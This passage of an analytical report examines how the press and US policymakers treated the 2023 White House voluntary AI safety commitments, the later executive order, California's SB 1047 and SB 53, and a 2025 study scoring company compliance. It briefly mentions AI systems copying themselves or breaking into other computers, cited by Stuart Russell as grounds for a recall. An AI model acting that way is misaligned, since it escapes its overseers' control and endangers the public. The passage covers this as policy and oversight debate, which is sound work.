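Six of the eight headlines contained "more" or "additional". The Post gave the running total in its subheading, which began with "15 companies" and is preserved in the Lifeboat Foundation's copy of the article, *Nvidia, Palantir and more companies join White House AI pledge*. In the second paragraph, the Post described the fifteen as among the most influential companies in the United States, although Cohere is Canadian and Stability AI is British. Axios said the new names showed "growing industry momentum".

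The increase from seven signatories to fifteen was somewhat newsworthy because it made the pledge look less like a private arrangement among the leaders and more like an industry norm. But the burden of signing varied by company. Wang and colleagues later pointed out that some commitments suited some companies poorly, such as stronger security for model weights at firms that largely didn't develop models. The significance of the new signatures depended more on the new definition of scope than on the total, but reporters left the definition out.

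Reporters also asked little about the companies themselves. DailyAI, a specialist news site, wrote that Palantir's presence "raises eyebrows" because of its military AI and surveillance technology. This was a good point, since the commitments contain no promise about military or police use. FedScoop, whose readers work in and around the federal government, quoted Akash Jain, president of Palantir's US government business, who had attended the meeting. He applauded the administration and called AI governance essential for "maintaining US leadership". The article didn't mention Palantir's military work.

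Most of the quotations came from prepared material. Five of the eight reports carried the same statement by Zients, that the administration was "pulling every lever we have to get this done". He had used the same metaphor with NPR in July, and in September no reporter asked what measures he meant. Adobe's general counsel, Dana Rao, appeared in the Post and Axios, and Axios reported that Adobe was using the occasion to seek support for the FAIR Act, a proposed bill on people's rights to their digital likenesses.

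At least two news organisations gave the September announcement less space than the July one. Reuters' first September version ran to five paragraphs and its later one to six, compared with at least 16 in its later July report. The New York Times story, as Deccan Herald printed it, has eight paragraphs, while the paper's July story didn't reach the question of enforcement until after the eighth paragraph. Story length doesn't show how many outlets covered each announcement, and nobody seems to have counted them.

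### The Senate's closed meeting

Technology reporters had plenty of other news to cover that week. Google's antitrust trial opened on the Tuesday and Apple unveiled a new iPhone. The Week's *The daily business briefing* (2023) led with those two stories the next morning. Also on the Tuesday, Microsoft's Brad Smith and Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, testified about AI rules to a Senate subcommittee. Nvidia's blog post covered the pledge in a few paragraphs and was mostly about Dally's testimony.

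The White House event competed for attention mainly with the first of nine planned AI forums, which Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer held behind closed doors on Wednesday 13 September. Axios' *CEOs tell senators* (2023) put attendance at more than 60 senators and 20 technology and civil society leaders, including Elon Musk, Bill Gates, Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai and Sam Altman. Musk said afterwards that the meeting "may go down in history as very important to the future of civilization". Axios' strongest quote from the White House event was Rao's remark that he was "really excited to see the White House step in".

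Six of the eight reports on the pledge also mentioned the Senate forum, all except those by Reuters and FedScoop. Saenz named seven of the executives expected at the Senate, but no company representative due at the White House. NPR's account of the forum, Michigan Public's *The who's who of the tech world meet with senators* (2023), called Musk and Zuckerberg "often warring executives". The Associated Press named both men in the headline of Jalonick and O'Brien (2023), *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours*.

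It is hard to tell how much the forum reduced coverage of the pledge. A second group of companies signing what looked like the same document would have been a smaller story than the first in any week, particularly without the president or the maker of ChatGPT. The forum also deserved more attention in one respect, because senators, unlike the White House, could write a law.

Four days after the July announcement, Fortune's AI newsletter (Fortune, 2023) asked Meta how its promise to protect model weights fitted with giving models away, and a spokesperson replied with the company's usual case for openness. *The U.S. government is getting serious about understanding A.I* (Lazzaro, 2023), published in the same newsletter on the morning of 12 September, led with Schumer's forum and who had been left out of it.

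## Which account of the pledge policymakers took up, 2023 to 2025

Most policymakers who spoke about the pledge both praised it and called it inadequate. Many then argued that a law could require companies to test their models and mark their images, since they had already agreed to do so. This argument was rare in the news reports. Speeches in the official record often combine achievement framing and limits framing in a single argument for legislation. Nothing in the two Senate hearings, the senators' statements, the executive order or the later California bills shows that anyone took this argument from the press.

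### The first statements from the Senate

On the day of the announcement, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer commended Biden for "securing important commitments" and asked for legislation to build on them in the Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Statement On President Biden Securing Safety Commitments*. He left out the word "voluntary", as most headlines did. He wanted Congress to work from his SAFE Innovation framework, an outline for AI laws he had presented in June.

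Schumer named no particular weakness in the pledge, and his praise for it may not have meant much. He had complimented the pledge and called for a law, and he responded in nearly the same way in October, when Biden signed an executive order on AI that, unlike the pledge, could compel companies to act. In the Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Statement On President Biden's Artificial Intelligence Executive Order*, he called the order "a massive step forward" and said that Congress had to add to it.

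On the Friday, Senator Mark Warner welcomed the administration's action but called the pledge "just the beginning" in the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Statement of U.S. Sen. Mark R. Warner on White House Action* (2023). The following Monday he wrote to Biden and, according to Axios, asked the administration to strengthen the commitments and extend them to a "wider range of AI products". The pledge's scope clause left out existing products, and no other senator came as close to raising this problem that week.

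Axios gathered reactions from four more senators by that Monday. Ed Markey said it was essential for Congress to pass further legislation. Angus King especially liked the plan to watermark AI-made content but wanted more. Richard Blumenthal tweeted that the White House guidelines were "a sound start, but unspecific & voluntary". Amy Klobuchar was pleased that the major companies had signed, and said Congress still had to act.

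Klobuchar had a personal reason for caution. Before social media companies introduced their own transparency measures, she had fought for the Honest Ads Act, a bill on online political advertising that never became law.

Five of the six senators were Democrats, and King was an independent who caucused with them. They had a political reason to praise Biden, and their criticism carried little risk because Biden had also called for new laws.

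### The hearing of 25 July 2023

Four days after the announcement, Blumenthal chaired a hearing of the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology. The witnesses were Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The transcript is in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

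Blumenthal's praise was stronger than almost anything in the news coverage. He called the White House event a "historic meeting" that had produced "profoundly significant" commitments, but in his next sentence he called them "unspecific and unenforceable". He added that on the most serious issues, companies had said only that they would give the problem attention.

That last complaint can be traced to Russell (2023), who pointed out in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* that the companies listed several kinds of unacceptable behaviour by AI systems but promised only to "give significant attention" to them. Blumenthal told the witnesses that he had read their testimony and credited them with noticing the weakness.

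Russell had found the phrase in the red-teaming promise, which doesn't oblige a company to act on bad results. He treated part of the companies' own list as a draft of what a law should forbid. If a system copied itself or broke into other computers, he wanted the government to withdraw it from the market immediately and perhaps fine the company. He expected the threat of a recall to push companies to research how to make their systems predictable.

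Blumenthal also said the companies' promises on security testing and transparency showed that "these goals are achievable" and would not stifle innovation. Most reporters covering the pledge had missed this point, but Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the former White House adviser, had made a similar one in his tweets.

Although Anthropic had signed the commitments on the Friday, Amodei told the senators that "private action is not enough". He wanted new models to pass safety tests before release, including tests by outside experts and by national security specialists in government. When Blumenthal asked whether companies should have to report dangerous incidents, Amodei said that the commitments covered some of this work but that much of the legal machinery was missing.

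Amodei described the watermarking pledge more accurately than much of the press. He said it mainly covered audio and visual material. He also explained that voters would learn little from a watermark alone, because the company that makes an image generator can embed a signal that software detects, but somebody still has to put a visible label on the picture wherever people see it. He thought companies could embed the signal and Congress should require the label.

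Such a law could also have benefited Anthropic by binding competitors who took less care. Amodei therefore had an interest in the matter, though that doesn't make him wrong about the gap.

Bengio's objection was about definitions. He suspected that the seven companies had "a different interpretation of what is a dangerous system", and he wanted the government to define the term and keep the definition up to date. He was speaking about companies that release their models' weights for anyone to use, which the commitments did not restrict.

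Near the end of the hearing, Blumenthal made the most concrete criticism of the day by comparing how two companies had tested whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic had spent months testing Claude 2 with leading biosecurity experts, while another company, he recalled hearing from Amodei, had used graduate students. Both could say they had red-teamed their models. For Blumenthal this showed why "voluntary nonspecific commitments are insufficient", and he warned that companies under economic pressure could cut corners. Robert Seamans had asked in his Forbes column who would do the testing, but Blumenthal's example came from a company that had signed the pledge.

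The Republicans on the panel showed less interest in the White House announcement. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, questioned Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic and asked whether Congress would "actually do anything" about large technology companies. Marsha Blackburn asked Russell whether the industry was mature enough to regulate itself, and he answered "No."

### The hearing of 12 September 2023

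The subcommittee met again on the day the second group of companies signed. Blumenthal and Hawley had released their own plan, the Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act, the week before, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI* (2023). Unlike the pledge, the plan would have required licences for companies developing high-risk AI, created an independent body to oversee them, and made companies liable when their products caused harm.

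The industry witnesses presented the pledge more favourably than the July witnesses had. In the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript *Oversight of A.I* (2025), Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, cited his company's endorsement of the commitments that day as one sign of its good intentions. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, connected the commitments to regulation. He supported an independent agency, licences for advanced models, and safety controls like those he saw starting to emerge in the White House commitments.

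Klobuchar asked Dally what Nvidia had done and what it planned to do. "We've done a lot already," he replied, describing software that blocks inappropriate questions, information cards about models, and tests for bias and safety. He named no new measure that Nvidia would take as a result of signing. Klobuchar thanked him and turned to another witness. The exchange supports the critics who thought companies had promised to carry on as before. A follow-up question about outside testers or bounties would have been a fair test of what the signature meant.

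Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, gave the strongest argument against relying on promises, although he did not name the pledge. He called transparency, work on bias and ethical principles "half measures" that were necessary but would not protect people by themselves. He said companies found it easy to commit to ethics but had no incentive to give up money for the good of society. Smith and Blumenthal both used his phrase, and Blumenthal closed the hearing by calling for "full measures, not half measures".

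Few senators were ready to write such a law. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, said that most of his colleagues knew little about AI beyond its potential to make life better or worse, and he expected Congress to take "baby steps". Blumenthal had hoped for legislation by the end of the year, but Congress did not pass the framework, and Schumer's forums did not produce a comprehensive law.

### The executive order and its revocation

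Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). It was much larger than the pledge. Harris and Jaikaran counted more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal bodies in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (2024).

The White House presented the order as a continuation of the pledge. Its fact sheet listed the work behind the companies' commitments among the earlier actions the order built on. A news report carried by Fortune (2023) that day also described the order as building on the commitments, without attributing the description to the White House. In that report, Jeff Zients recalled Biden telling his staff not to move "at a normal government pace".

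The order made parts of two promises binding. Under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, companies training the most powerful models had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected model weights, and their red-teaming results. The main threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, more than any model then on the market was thought to have used. Like the July pledge, the order therefore applied mainly to the next generation of models, but it replaced the vague phrase "overall more powerful" with a number.

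Most of the other specific promises stayed voluntary. Test results went to the government, but the order gave the public no right to see them. Biden told the Commerce Department to study watermarking methods and write guidance for federal agencies, but did not require companies to watermark anything. Companies also did not have to hold back a model that did badly in testing, the gap Russell had pointed out in July.

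In the order's section on work abroad, Biden also told officials to encourage allies to support voluntary commitments similar to those American companies had made. The administration was thus turning parts of the pledge into legal duties at home while recommending the voluntary version to other governments.

The White House described the commitments more warmly over time. In July 2023 it called them "only a first step", and in September "an important bridge to government action". When Apple signed in July 2024, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) described them as "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation". The earlier phrases presented the commitments as temporary, but "cornerstones" suggested that they would last. They had begun to look permanent because Congress had still passed no general AI law.

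Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal it on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas, and had called for AI development rooted in free speech. That objection fits neither framing of the pledge. Both assume that making AI safer is a proper aim for government, and they differ over whether the pledge achieved it. The objection is closer to that of NewsBusters, which in July 2023 portrayed the commitments as a possible cover for silencing the administration's opponents. Conservatives had made similar complaints about social media for years, so the resemblance does not show that NewsBusters influenced the platform.

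Revocation ended the reporting duties. It did not end the pledge, which was still meant to last until regulation replaced it.

### California's bills

California's legislature came closer than Congress to turning such promises into law. In 2024 it passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. The state attorney general could have sued companies that did not comply.

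Wiener repeatedly argued that SB 1047 required large AI companies to do only the safety testing they had already committed to. Blumenthal had made the same argument in July 2023, but Wiener applied it to a specific bill. Among the signatories, Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic concluded after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI said that such rules should come from the federal government. A company can consistently favour testing and oppose a particular law requiring it, but the opposition showed that signing the commitments did not mean accepting a legal duty to keep them.

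Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost without considering whether anyone used them in risky settings. He agreed that safety rules should be enforceable, and he did not argue that the companies' promises made a law unnecessary. Wiener replied that the companies had made "admirable commitments", but that voluntary ones "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

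Exactly a year later, Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53. The law requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, issue a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Companies can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The duty to publish model reports resembles the pledge's sixth promise, and it also allows companies to withhold information whose release would endanger the public.

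In the findings at the start of SB 53, legislators wrote that major developers had already made it good practice to publish safety plans. But not all of them reported consistently or fully enough, according to the findings, so the state had to make reporting mandatory. This approach treats existing promises as a minimum standard for everyone.

However, the California bills are less closely connected to the White House pledge than they appear. Neither is presented as a version of the July 2023 text. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, many of the same companies separately promised to publish safety plans, and SB 53's requirement for such plans is closer to that promise. When Wiener spoke of what companies had "committed" to do, he could have meant either the White House pledge or the Seoul promise.

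### Three uses of the pledge

The table shows how the main speakers and documents used the commitments. "Weakness" means the speaker identified something missing, beyond saying that more needed to be done. "Basis for rules" means the speaker or document treated the commitments as something binding rules should build on or enforce.

| Speaker or document | Progress | Weakness | Basis for rules |
|---|---|---|---|
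| Schumer, 21 July 2023 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Warner, 21 and 24 July 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blumenthal, 25 July 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amodei, 25 July 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Russell, 25 July 2023 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Smith, 12 September 2023 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dally, 12 September 2023 | Yes | No | No |
| White House on its order, October 2023 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wiener on SB 1047, 2024 (company promises in general) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

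Dally is the only person in the table who used the pledge purely as reassurance. The selection favours people who wanted rules, because they held the hearings and wrote the bills. Senators who saw no need for a law had less reason to mention the commitments.

### Whether the press shaped these views

There is no direct trace of press influence on what these policymakers said about the pledge. None of them cited an article about it, which would be the clearest sign, or repeated a mistake that first appeared in a news report. A repeated mistake would be better evidence than shared wording, because two people who read the same document often use the same words but are much less likely to make the same error independently. If a senator had said that the companies promised to watermark text or to make AI free of bias, for example, the claim would probably have come from Reuters or one of the outlets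 that reprinted it.

Nobody at either hearing made those mistakes. King came closest when he tweeted about watermarking "AI-generated content", singling out the same promise as many headline writers. But he could have got both the promise and the wording from the White House fact sheet.

Senators did cite news coverage on subjects other than the pledge. In July Hawley read from a Wall Street Journal article about Kenyan workers who had screened disturbing material for ChatGPT, and had it entered into the record. He also mentioned Financial Times reporting on Google's investment in Anthropic. In September he held up a New York Times article about Microsoft's chatbot urging a journalist to leave his wife, and quoted Protocol, a technology magazine, on Microsoft's role in China.

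This silence is weaker evidence than it appears. Hawley, the senator who cited articles, barely mentioned the commitments. Blumenthal discussed them at length but cited no news articles on any subject, so he might have relied on one without saying so.

The policymakers' wording that can be traced comes mostly from the White House. Schumer, Markey and Klobuchar all used forms of the verb "secure", as the administration had in the title of its July fact sheet. In September Klobuchar told Dally that companies were taking steps to "move toward safe, secure, and transparent development" of AI. That phrase originated in the fact sheet, though she may have come across it in a news story.

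Other phrases came from witnesses, including Blumenthal's complaint about "attention", which he got from Russell, and "half measures", which he got from Hartzog. In September he said he could "tie the proposals to specific comments made by Sam Altman or others" who had testified. The transcripts support this for Russell and Hartzog, although a senator has good reason to flatter his witnesses.

There is little evidence for another possibility, that policymakers and reporters listened to the same critics. None of the critics quoted in the main July news reports testified at either hearing. The one clear overlap is the Center for AI and Digital Policy. Merve Hickok of the Center was the only critic in the eight September news reports, and on the same day Blumenthal entered a letter from the organisation into the hearing record. Russell had already borrowed one of the group's proposals in July,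 a duty to build an off switch into AI systems, which was not part of the pledge. So the Senate was hearing from the group before the New York Times quoted it on the second round of signatures.

The memory of social media was more widely shared among reporters and policymakers. Biden, Blumenthal, Hawley, Klobuchar and Blackburn all said that government had acted too late on it, and Axios explained the senators' doubts in the same way. People who had watched technology companies promise to regulate themselves in the 2010s could be suspicious in 2023 without reading an article about the pledge.

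The best-supported explanation is that the government had planned binding rules before anyone reported on the pledge, so coverage of it cannot have caused those plans. An official previewed the executive order on the Thursday press call. On the Friday, VentureBeat quoted the White House as saying it was developing the order and would pursue bipartisan legislation. PBS described the commitments that day as an immediate way to address risks ahead of a longer push for laws. Schumer's framework dated from June, and Blumenthal and Hawley had introduced their first AI bill weeks before the July hearing.

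This explains why policymakers wanted rules, but not why they criticised the pledge in the terms they did. The simplest explanation for those terms is that Blumenthal had expert witnesses and the pledge's full text was short and public.

Warner's letter is the best remaining candidate for press influence. He wrote it three days after the Associated Press added the paragraph on the scope clause to its story, and in September the White House redefined which models the pledge covered. No evidence shows that Warner's staff learned of the problem from that paragraph or that his letter influenced the new definition, and his staff could have found the clause in the document. If both did happen, the paragraph helped change the pledge itself. Drafts of the letter or emails between his office and the White House might settle the question.

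## Later reporting on whether the companies kept their promises

The White House had appointed nobody to check whether the companies kept their promises, so journalists did it first, around the July 2024 anniversary, and four university researchers followed in 2025. The companies had clearly done some of what they promised, but for much of the rest they had published too little for outsiders to tell.

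### The first anniversary

On 22 July 2024 MIT Technology Review published the most thorough check by a news organisation, *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (Heikkila, 2024). Heikkila asked the seven July signatories what they had done about each of the eight commitments and invited outside researchers to comment. Every company except Inflection replied.

Wang and colleagues, who carried out the 2025 study, later wrote that the replies contained evidence that the companies had done technical work such as red-teaming and watermarking, and had invested in safety research. The replies contained less evidence that the companies had shared information, rewarded outsiders for finding flaws or published reports.

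The weak results on public reporting are the hardest to excuse. Outsiders may never hear about information that a company shares privately with a rival, but they should be able to find a public report.

Heikkila relied on the companies' own accounts, and their replies were brief, so the outside comments were important. One came from Merve Hickok, whom the New York Times had quoted on the September 2023 signatures. The University of Michigan School of Information, where she lectures, repeated her view that there were "some good practices" but that companies were "nowhere near where we need them to be" on governance and the protection of rights. Her standard was higher than the one the companies had signed, since the commitments contain little about rights beyond privacy and discrimination.

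Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* had a harsher headline than its text supported. Its main source was Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed AI companies' safety work on his site AI Lab Watch. He thought the companies had repeatedly failed to meet commitments, but that most companies were technically meeting most of them, often weakly.

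The best example was the promise to reward people who find flaws. Google, Microsoft and Meta all ran bounty programmes, which satisfied the wording, but the programmes excluded jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) and cases where a model helps someone do harm. The full text was more specific about bounties than Kevin Roose had realised in his July 2023 column. But Stein-Perlman pointed out that it was still so loose that a programme could leave out many problems with models and arguably comply.

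Transformer also reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, one of the dangers on the red-teaming list. Meta replied that it tested whether its models could carry out cyberattacks independently, which could be a step towards self-copying. But the July 2023 text required this testing only for models more powerful than any then on the market. Transformer didn't mention that clause or ask whether either company had released such a model. Most first-day coverage had also missed the clause, but a year later the omission made the companies look worse.

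The article said that people had seen the pledge "at the time as a landmark event", which exaggerates the original welcome and makes the later disappointment look greater. Senator Richard Blumenthal had called the White House meeting "historic", but neither "landmark" nor "historic" appeared in any of the 29 headlines from July 2023, and within days several commentators had dismissed the commitments as toothless.

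### How reporters covered Apple's signature

Four days after MIT Technology Review published its findings, the White House announced that Apple had signed the commitments. None of seven reports on the announcement opened with how well the first fifteen companies had kept them.

The headlines were much like those of the year before. Three of the six compared here used "safeguards": Bloomberg Law's *Apple to Adopt Voluntary AI Safeguards Established by Biden* (2024), AFP's *Apple agrees to abide by White House AI safeguards* (2024) and Engadget's *Apple agrees to stick by Biden administration's voluntary AI safeguards*. "Abide by" and "stick by" make the commitments sound like rules that companies can be punished for breaking. All six headlines also attributed the commitments to Biden, the White House or the government, although the first signatories had helped write them.

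The word "voluntary" appeared in three of the six later headlines, compared with five of 29 in July 2023. The sample is too small to prove that editors had become more careful.

Some later reports misstated the pledge's origin. MacRumors' *Apple Agrees to Follow President Biden's AI Safety Guidelines* (2024) described the safeguards as part of an executive order, which would have made them sound more official than they were. Biden signed his order three months after the first companies made their promises. In *Apple Joins Voluntary U.S. Government Commitment to AI Safety*, Crouse (2024) dated the first announcement to September 2023 instead of July. Crouse also wrote that the companies would "watermark AI content", omitting, as earlier coverage had, that the promise covered only sound and pictures. Engadget correctly wrote "AI-generated images and audio".

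The Washington Times stressed the pledge's weaknesses in 2023, but its later article (2024) opened with Apple "signing a pledge to make artificial intelligence tools safe" and then quoted the White House's description of the commitments as "cornerstones". Tech Brew's *Apple is the latest tech giant to sign onto White House’s AI* (2024) was more sceptical, mentioning in its second paragraph that experts doubted a pledge with no "teeth".

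### Sixteen companies and thirty questions

Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, of Brown, Harvard and Stanford universities, released the first systematic check of whether the companies had kept their promises in August 2025. By then Donald Trump had revoked Biden's executive order, but nobody had withdrawn the commitments.

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage in the text. They scored each of the 16 companies on what it had published by 31 December 2024, including blog posts, technical reports and product policies. They ignored leaks, news stories and outside analysis, partly so that every company controlled its own score. For indicators about a particular model, they used the company's flagship.

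Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and question, recording a source and a quotation for each. They agreed on 363, or about 76%. All four then discussed the rest until they settled on a score.

The average was 53%. (Other versions and passages of the paper have 52% or 54%.) No company had full marks.

| Company | Signed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83% |
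| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80% |
| Google | July 2023 | 77% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | July 2023 | 67% |
| IBM | September 2023 | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | September 2023 | 50% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 43% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 37% |
| Adobe, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | September 2023 | 37% |
| Apple | July 2024 | 13% |

Apple scored poorly, satisfying four of the 30 indicators, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off, while every other company had had at least 15 months. Apple had said it intended to label AI-made images, but the researchers gave no credit for intentions.

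The six highest-scoring companies all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that four of them had founded days after signing the commitments. Amazon and Meta, whose absence commentators had noticed in 2023, joined in May 2024. Membership raised a company's score because the researchers counted it as evidence of sharing information with other companies.

### One question in detail

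In the seventh commitment, the companies promise to empower their trust and safety teams. Wang and colleagues tested this by checking whether a company's published documents identified such a team and showed that it had either adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

Only Google and Inflection passed. Google's trust and safety team reviewed products before launch, and Inflection had authorised its team to use a full range of tools to block malicious users. Apple failed because it had not explained what power its "Responsible AI" team had. OpenAI failed because the researchers found no mention of a trust and safety team, though it had set up a Safety and Security Committee.

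OpenAI's result shows how much an assessment can depend on what a body is called. The promise was about trust and safety teams, and the researchers had decided to stay close to the wording. That left them little choice but to give no credit for a board committee, even though such a committee may have more power over a product launch than a trust and safety team.

Google's pass is equally limited as evidence. The test can't detect the cuts to these teams that had worried Brandie Nonnecke in 2023.

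### What a zero means

A score of zero means that the researchers didn't find enough published evidence, not that the company did nothing. The companies had promised to publish information under only the sixth of the eight commitments, on public reports, so a company could keep any of the other seven without disclosing it and score zero. Wang and colleagues stated this limit but still thought it fair to judge companies on their disclosures, because the pledge was public and prominent and the companies had spoken in favour of transparency.

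Salesforce had carried out 19 internal red-teaming exercises and two external ones, according to tables published by Wang and colleagues, but it got no marks for them because it hadn't disclosed enough about what they covered or how they worked. IBM sold security services to its clients, including protection against insider threats, but scored zero on protecting model weights because it hadn't stated clearly that it used those services for its own models.

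The problem is greatest for the commitment to secure model weights, which received the lowest scores. According to the paper's abstract, the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. But a company with excellent security has a good reason not to describe it, because the description would help thieves. The researchers acknowledged this but noted that for each of the three questions on weights, at least one company had published something. Anthropic, for example, had disclosed that it had a programme for detecting insider threats, which a company can do without revealing how the programme works.

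The figures on weights are also inconsistent. In the tables, Palantir gets full marks on all three questions because the researchers didn't think it developed frontier models. With those marks included, the average is 23% and ten companies score zero. The reported average of 17% and count of 11 zeros are correct only if Palantir scores zero. Excluding Palantir, which seems fairer, gives the other 15 companies an average of 18%, so the conclusion hardly changes.

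Default marks had a larger effect on watermarking, which had the highest average score, at 92%. Half of the companies didn't make models that produce sound or pictures, but the researchers still gave each of them all four marks. Scale AI received four of its 11 marks this way. Without those questions, its score falls from 37% to 27%.

Other marks were easy to earn. All 16 companies received passing marks for joining a forum because they had joined a consortium run by the government's AI Safety Institute. Cohere, Scale AI and Stability AI received passing marks for external red-teaming because they had taken part in the public challenge at DEF CON that NPR had mentioned in July 2023. All 16 also received passing marks for reporting what their models could do, which companies do anyway to attract customers.

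The researchers scored each company's flagship model without applying the threshold in the July text, which may have been unfair to some July signatories. Microsoft's flagship was Phi-4, which the company had introduced as a small language model, so Microsoft could have lost points over a model its promises did not cover.

Scores based on published evidence can also make a company look better than it should. Transformer cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o into one week. A whistleblower had told the Post that staff planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. The researchers' rules excluded this kind of evidence, and OpenAI was scored on o1, a later model for which it had published a detailed safety report. Its 83% is a good score for documentation, but may not reflect how carefully it tested.

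The two checks contradict each other on bug bounties. Transformer reported that OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models, while Wang and colleagues gave the company a mark for extending the programme to cover them. OpenAI might have widened the programme in the second half of 2024, but the mark looks doubtful because the researchers based it on the company's 2023 announcement of the programme.

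### Headlines about broken promises

The study gave reporters numbers and a ranking of the companies, both of which the 2023 pledge had lacked. Even so, no major news organisation seems to have made it a headline story.

The abstract includes the 17% and the 11 zeros and describes the scores as based on "publicly disclosed behavior", but it doesn't explain that the companies had mostly never promised to disclose anything. A reporter who relied on it could easily have misreported the findings. For example, a headline announcing that 11 companies had failed to secure their models would have been false, because the researchers had established only that those companies had published no adequate evidence.

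Other checks did produce headlines about broken promises. Transformer ran one, but the article below it said that outsiders could see only part of what companies did. It quoted Grant Fergusson of EPIC, the campaign group that had asked for enforceable rules in 2023. He thought the companies had assembled "the trappings" of responsible development without much follow-through, but said poor transparency made compliance hard to track. Companies that claimed to have done thorough red-teaming had not shown what they tested for or what they found.

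By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, was a regular source of such grades for reporters. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered its latest report, for which seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. According to the article, the grades were based largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures, along with a survey that five of the companies had completed.

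That note gave readers more information about the basis for a claim than most had received from the 2023 coverage, but it left out the implication that a low grade may reflect a company's silence. The four companies that didn't answer the survey were Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, none of which had signed the White House commitments. The grades are therefore a poor guide to whether companies kept those promises, although a reader who remembered the 2023 pledge might well connect it with "pledges" in the headline.

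In the first reports in 2023, careless summaries mostly made the pledge look stronger than it was. In later checks on the companies, a headline could make them look worse than anyone had shown them to be by presenting missing evidence as a broken promise.

### Which of the 2023 criticisms held up

Of the criticisms of the commitments, vagueness was the best supported by later evidence. Wang and colleagues had to write their own criteria for a pass because the text contained none. Even with those criteria, the two scorers disagreed on 117 of 480 decisions, and the researchers named the ambiguous wording as a main cause. The scorers' 76% agreement rate is respectable but not high, since two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time.

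The promise to protect children was especially hard to score. Meta earned the point for working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. The researchers doubted that promises this broad meant much.

Critics were also right that the lack of official monitoring would matter, because it let companies declare their own success. Meta claimed to have kept its promise on sharing information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond what was already public. Salesforce claimed credit for a bounty programme without specifying that it covered its AI systems. Anthropic did better, with a web page that listed each of its commitments beside what it had done. The researchers suggested that other companies copy this format and that future pledges require a public report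 after six months.

Tim Fist predicted in 2023 that outsiders would struggle to verify security in particular. The results on model weights support his prediction, whether the companies' security was good or bad.

DeepLearning.AI's newsletter had judged every commitment except watermarking relatively easy to fulfil. But even among companies that made sound or pictures, the average score on watermarking was 84%, higher than for any other commitment. The researchers checked mainly whether companies had marking and detection tools. They didn't test whether the marks survived editing, so Ben Zhao's objection on that point may still have been right.

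The only one of the 30 indicators that no company satisfied was on helping citizens understand AI. It fell under the eighth commitment, to use AI for public problems, which Roose had thought too harmless for anyone to object to. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a $2 million fund for AI education. The researchers gave OpenAI no mark for it because the fund's description covered what AI can do but not its limits. A more generous scorer would have given OpenAI the mark.

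James Steyer warned that companies often don't live up to voluntary pledges, but the scores don't prove that happened here. They show that many promises had no public evidence behind them, and companies may have kept those promises without disclosing it.

The data also can't establish whether the pledge changed what companies did, which was the issue behind the complaint that it described existing practice. Finding out would require asking the same 30 questions about the companies as they were in early 2023, or about similar companies that never signed. Wang and colleagues did neither, and recommended that companies report what they had changed because of the commitments.

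The July signatories averaged 69% and the September group about 45%. The researchers thought the first companies' business practices probably already suited the commitments, so the gap doesn't show that signing earlier made companies safer. The critics would have expected such a fit, since those companies had helped to write the list.

Individual marks support both sides. OpenAI earned credit for a bounty programme it already had when it signed. OpenAI and Anthropic also earned credit for agreeing to give access to new models to the AI Safety Institute, which didn't exist in July 2023. The pledge may have made those agreements easier to reach, but Biden's executive order came in between, and the published record doesn't show which mattered more.

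## How the press covered the voluntary pledges of 2026

The Trump administration introduced two voluntary schemes for AI companies in 2026. By then, reporters could look up how little outsiders had been able to verify about the 2023 pledges, but hardly any seem to have mentioned those pledges. Compared with July 2023, more editors put "voluntary" in their headlines, but the two biggest news agencies were slower to explain what the new pledges lacked.

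### An invitation in June and an accord in September

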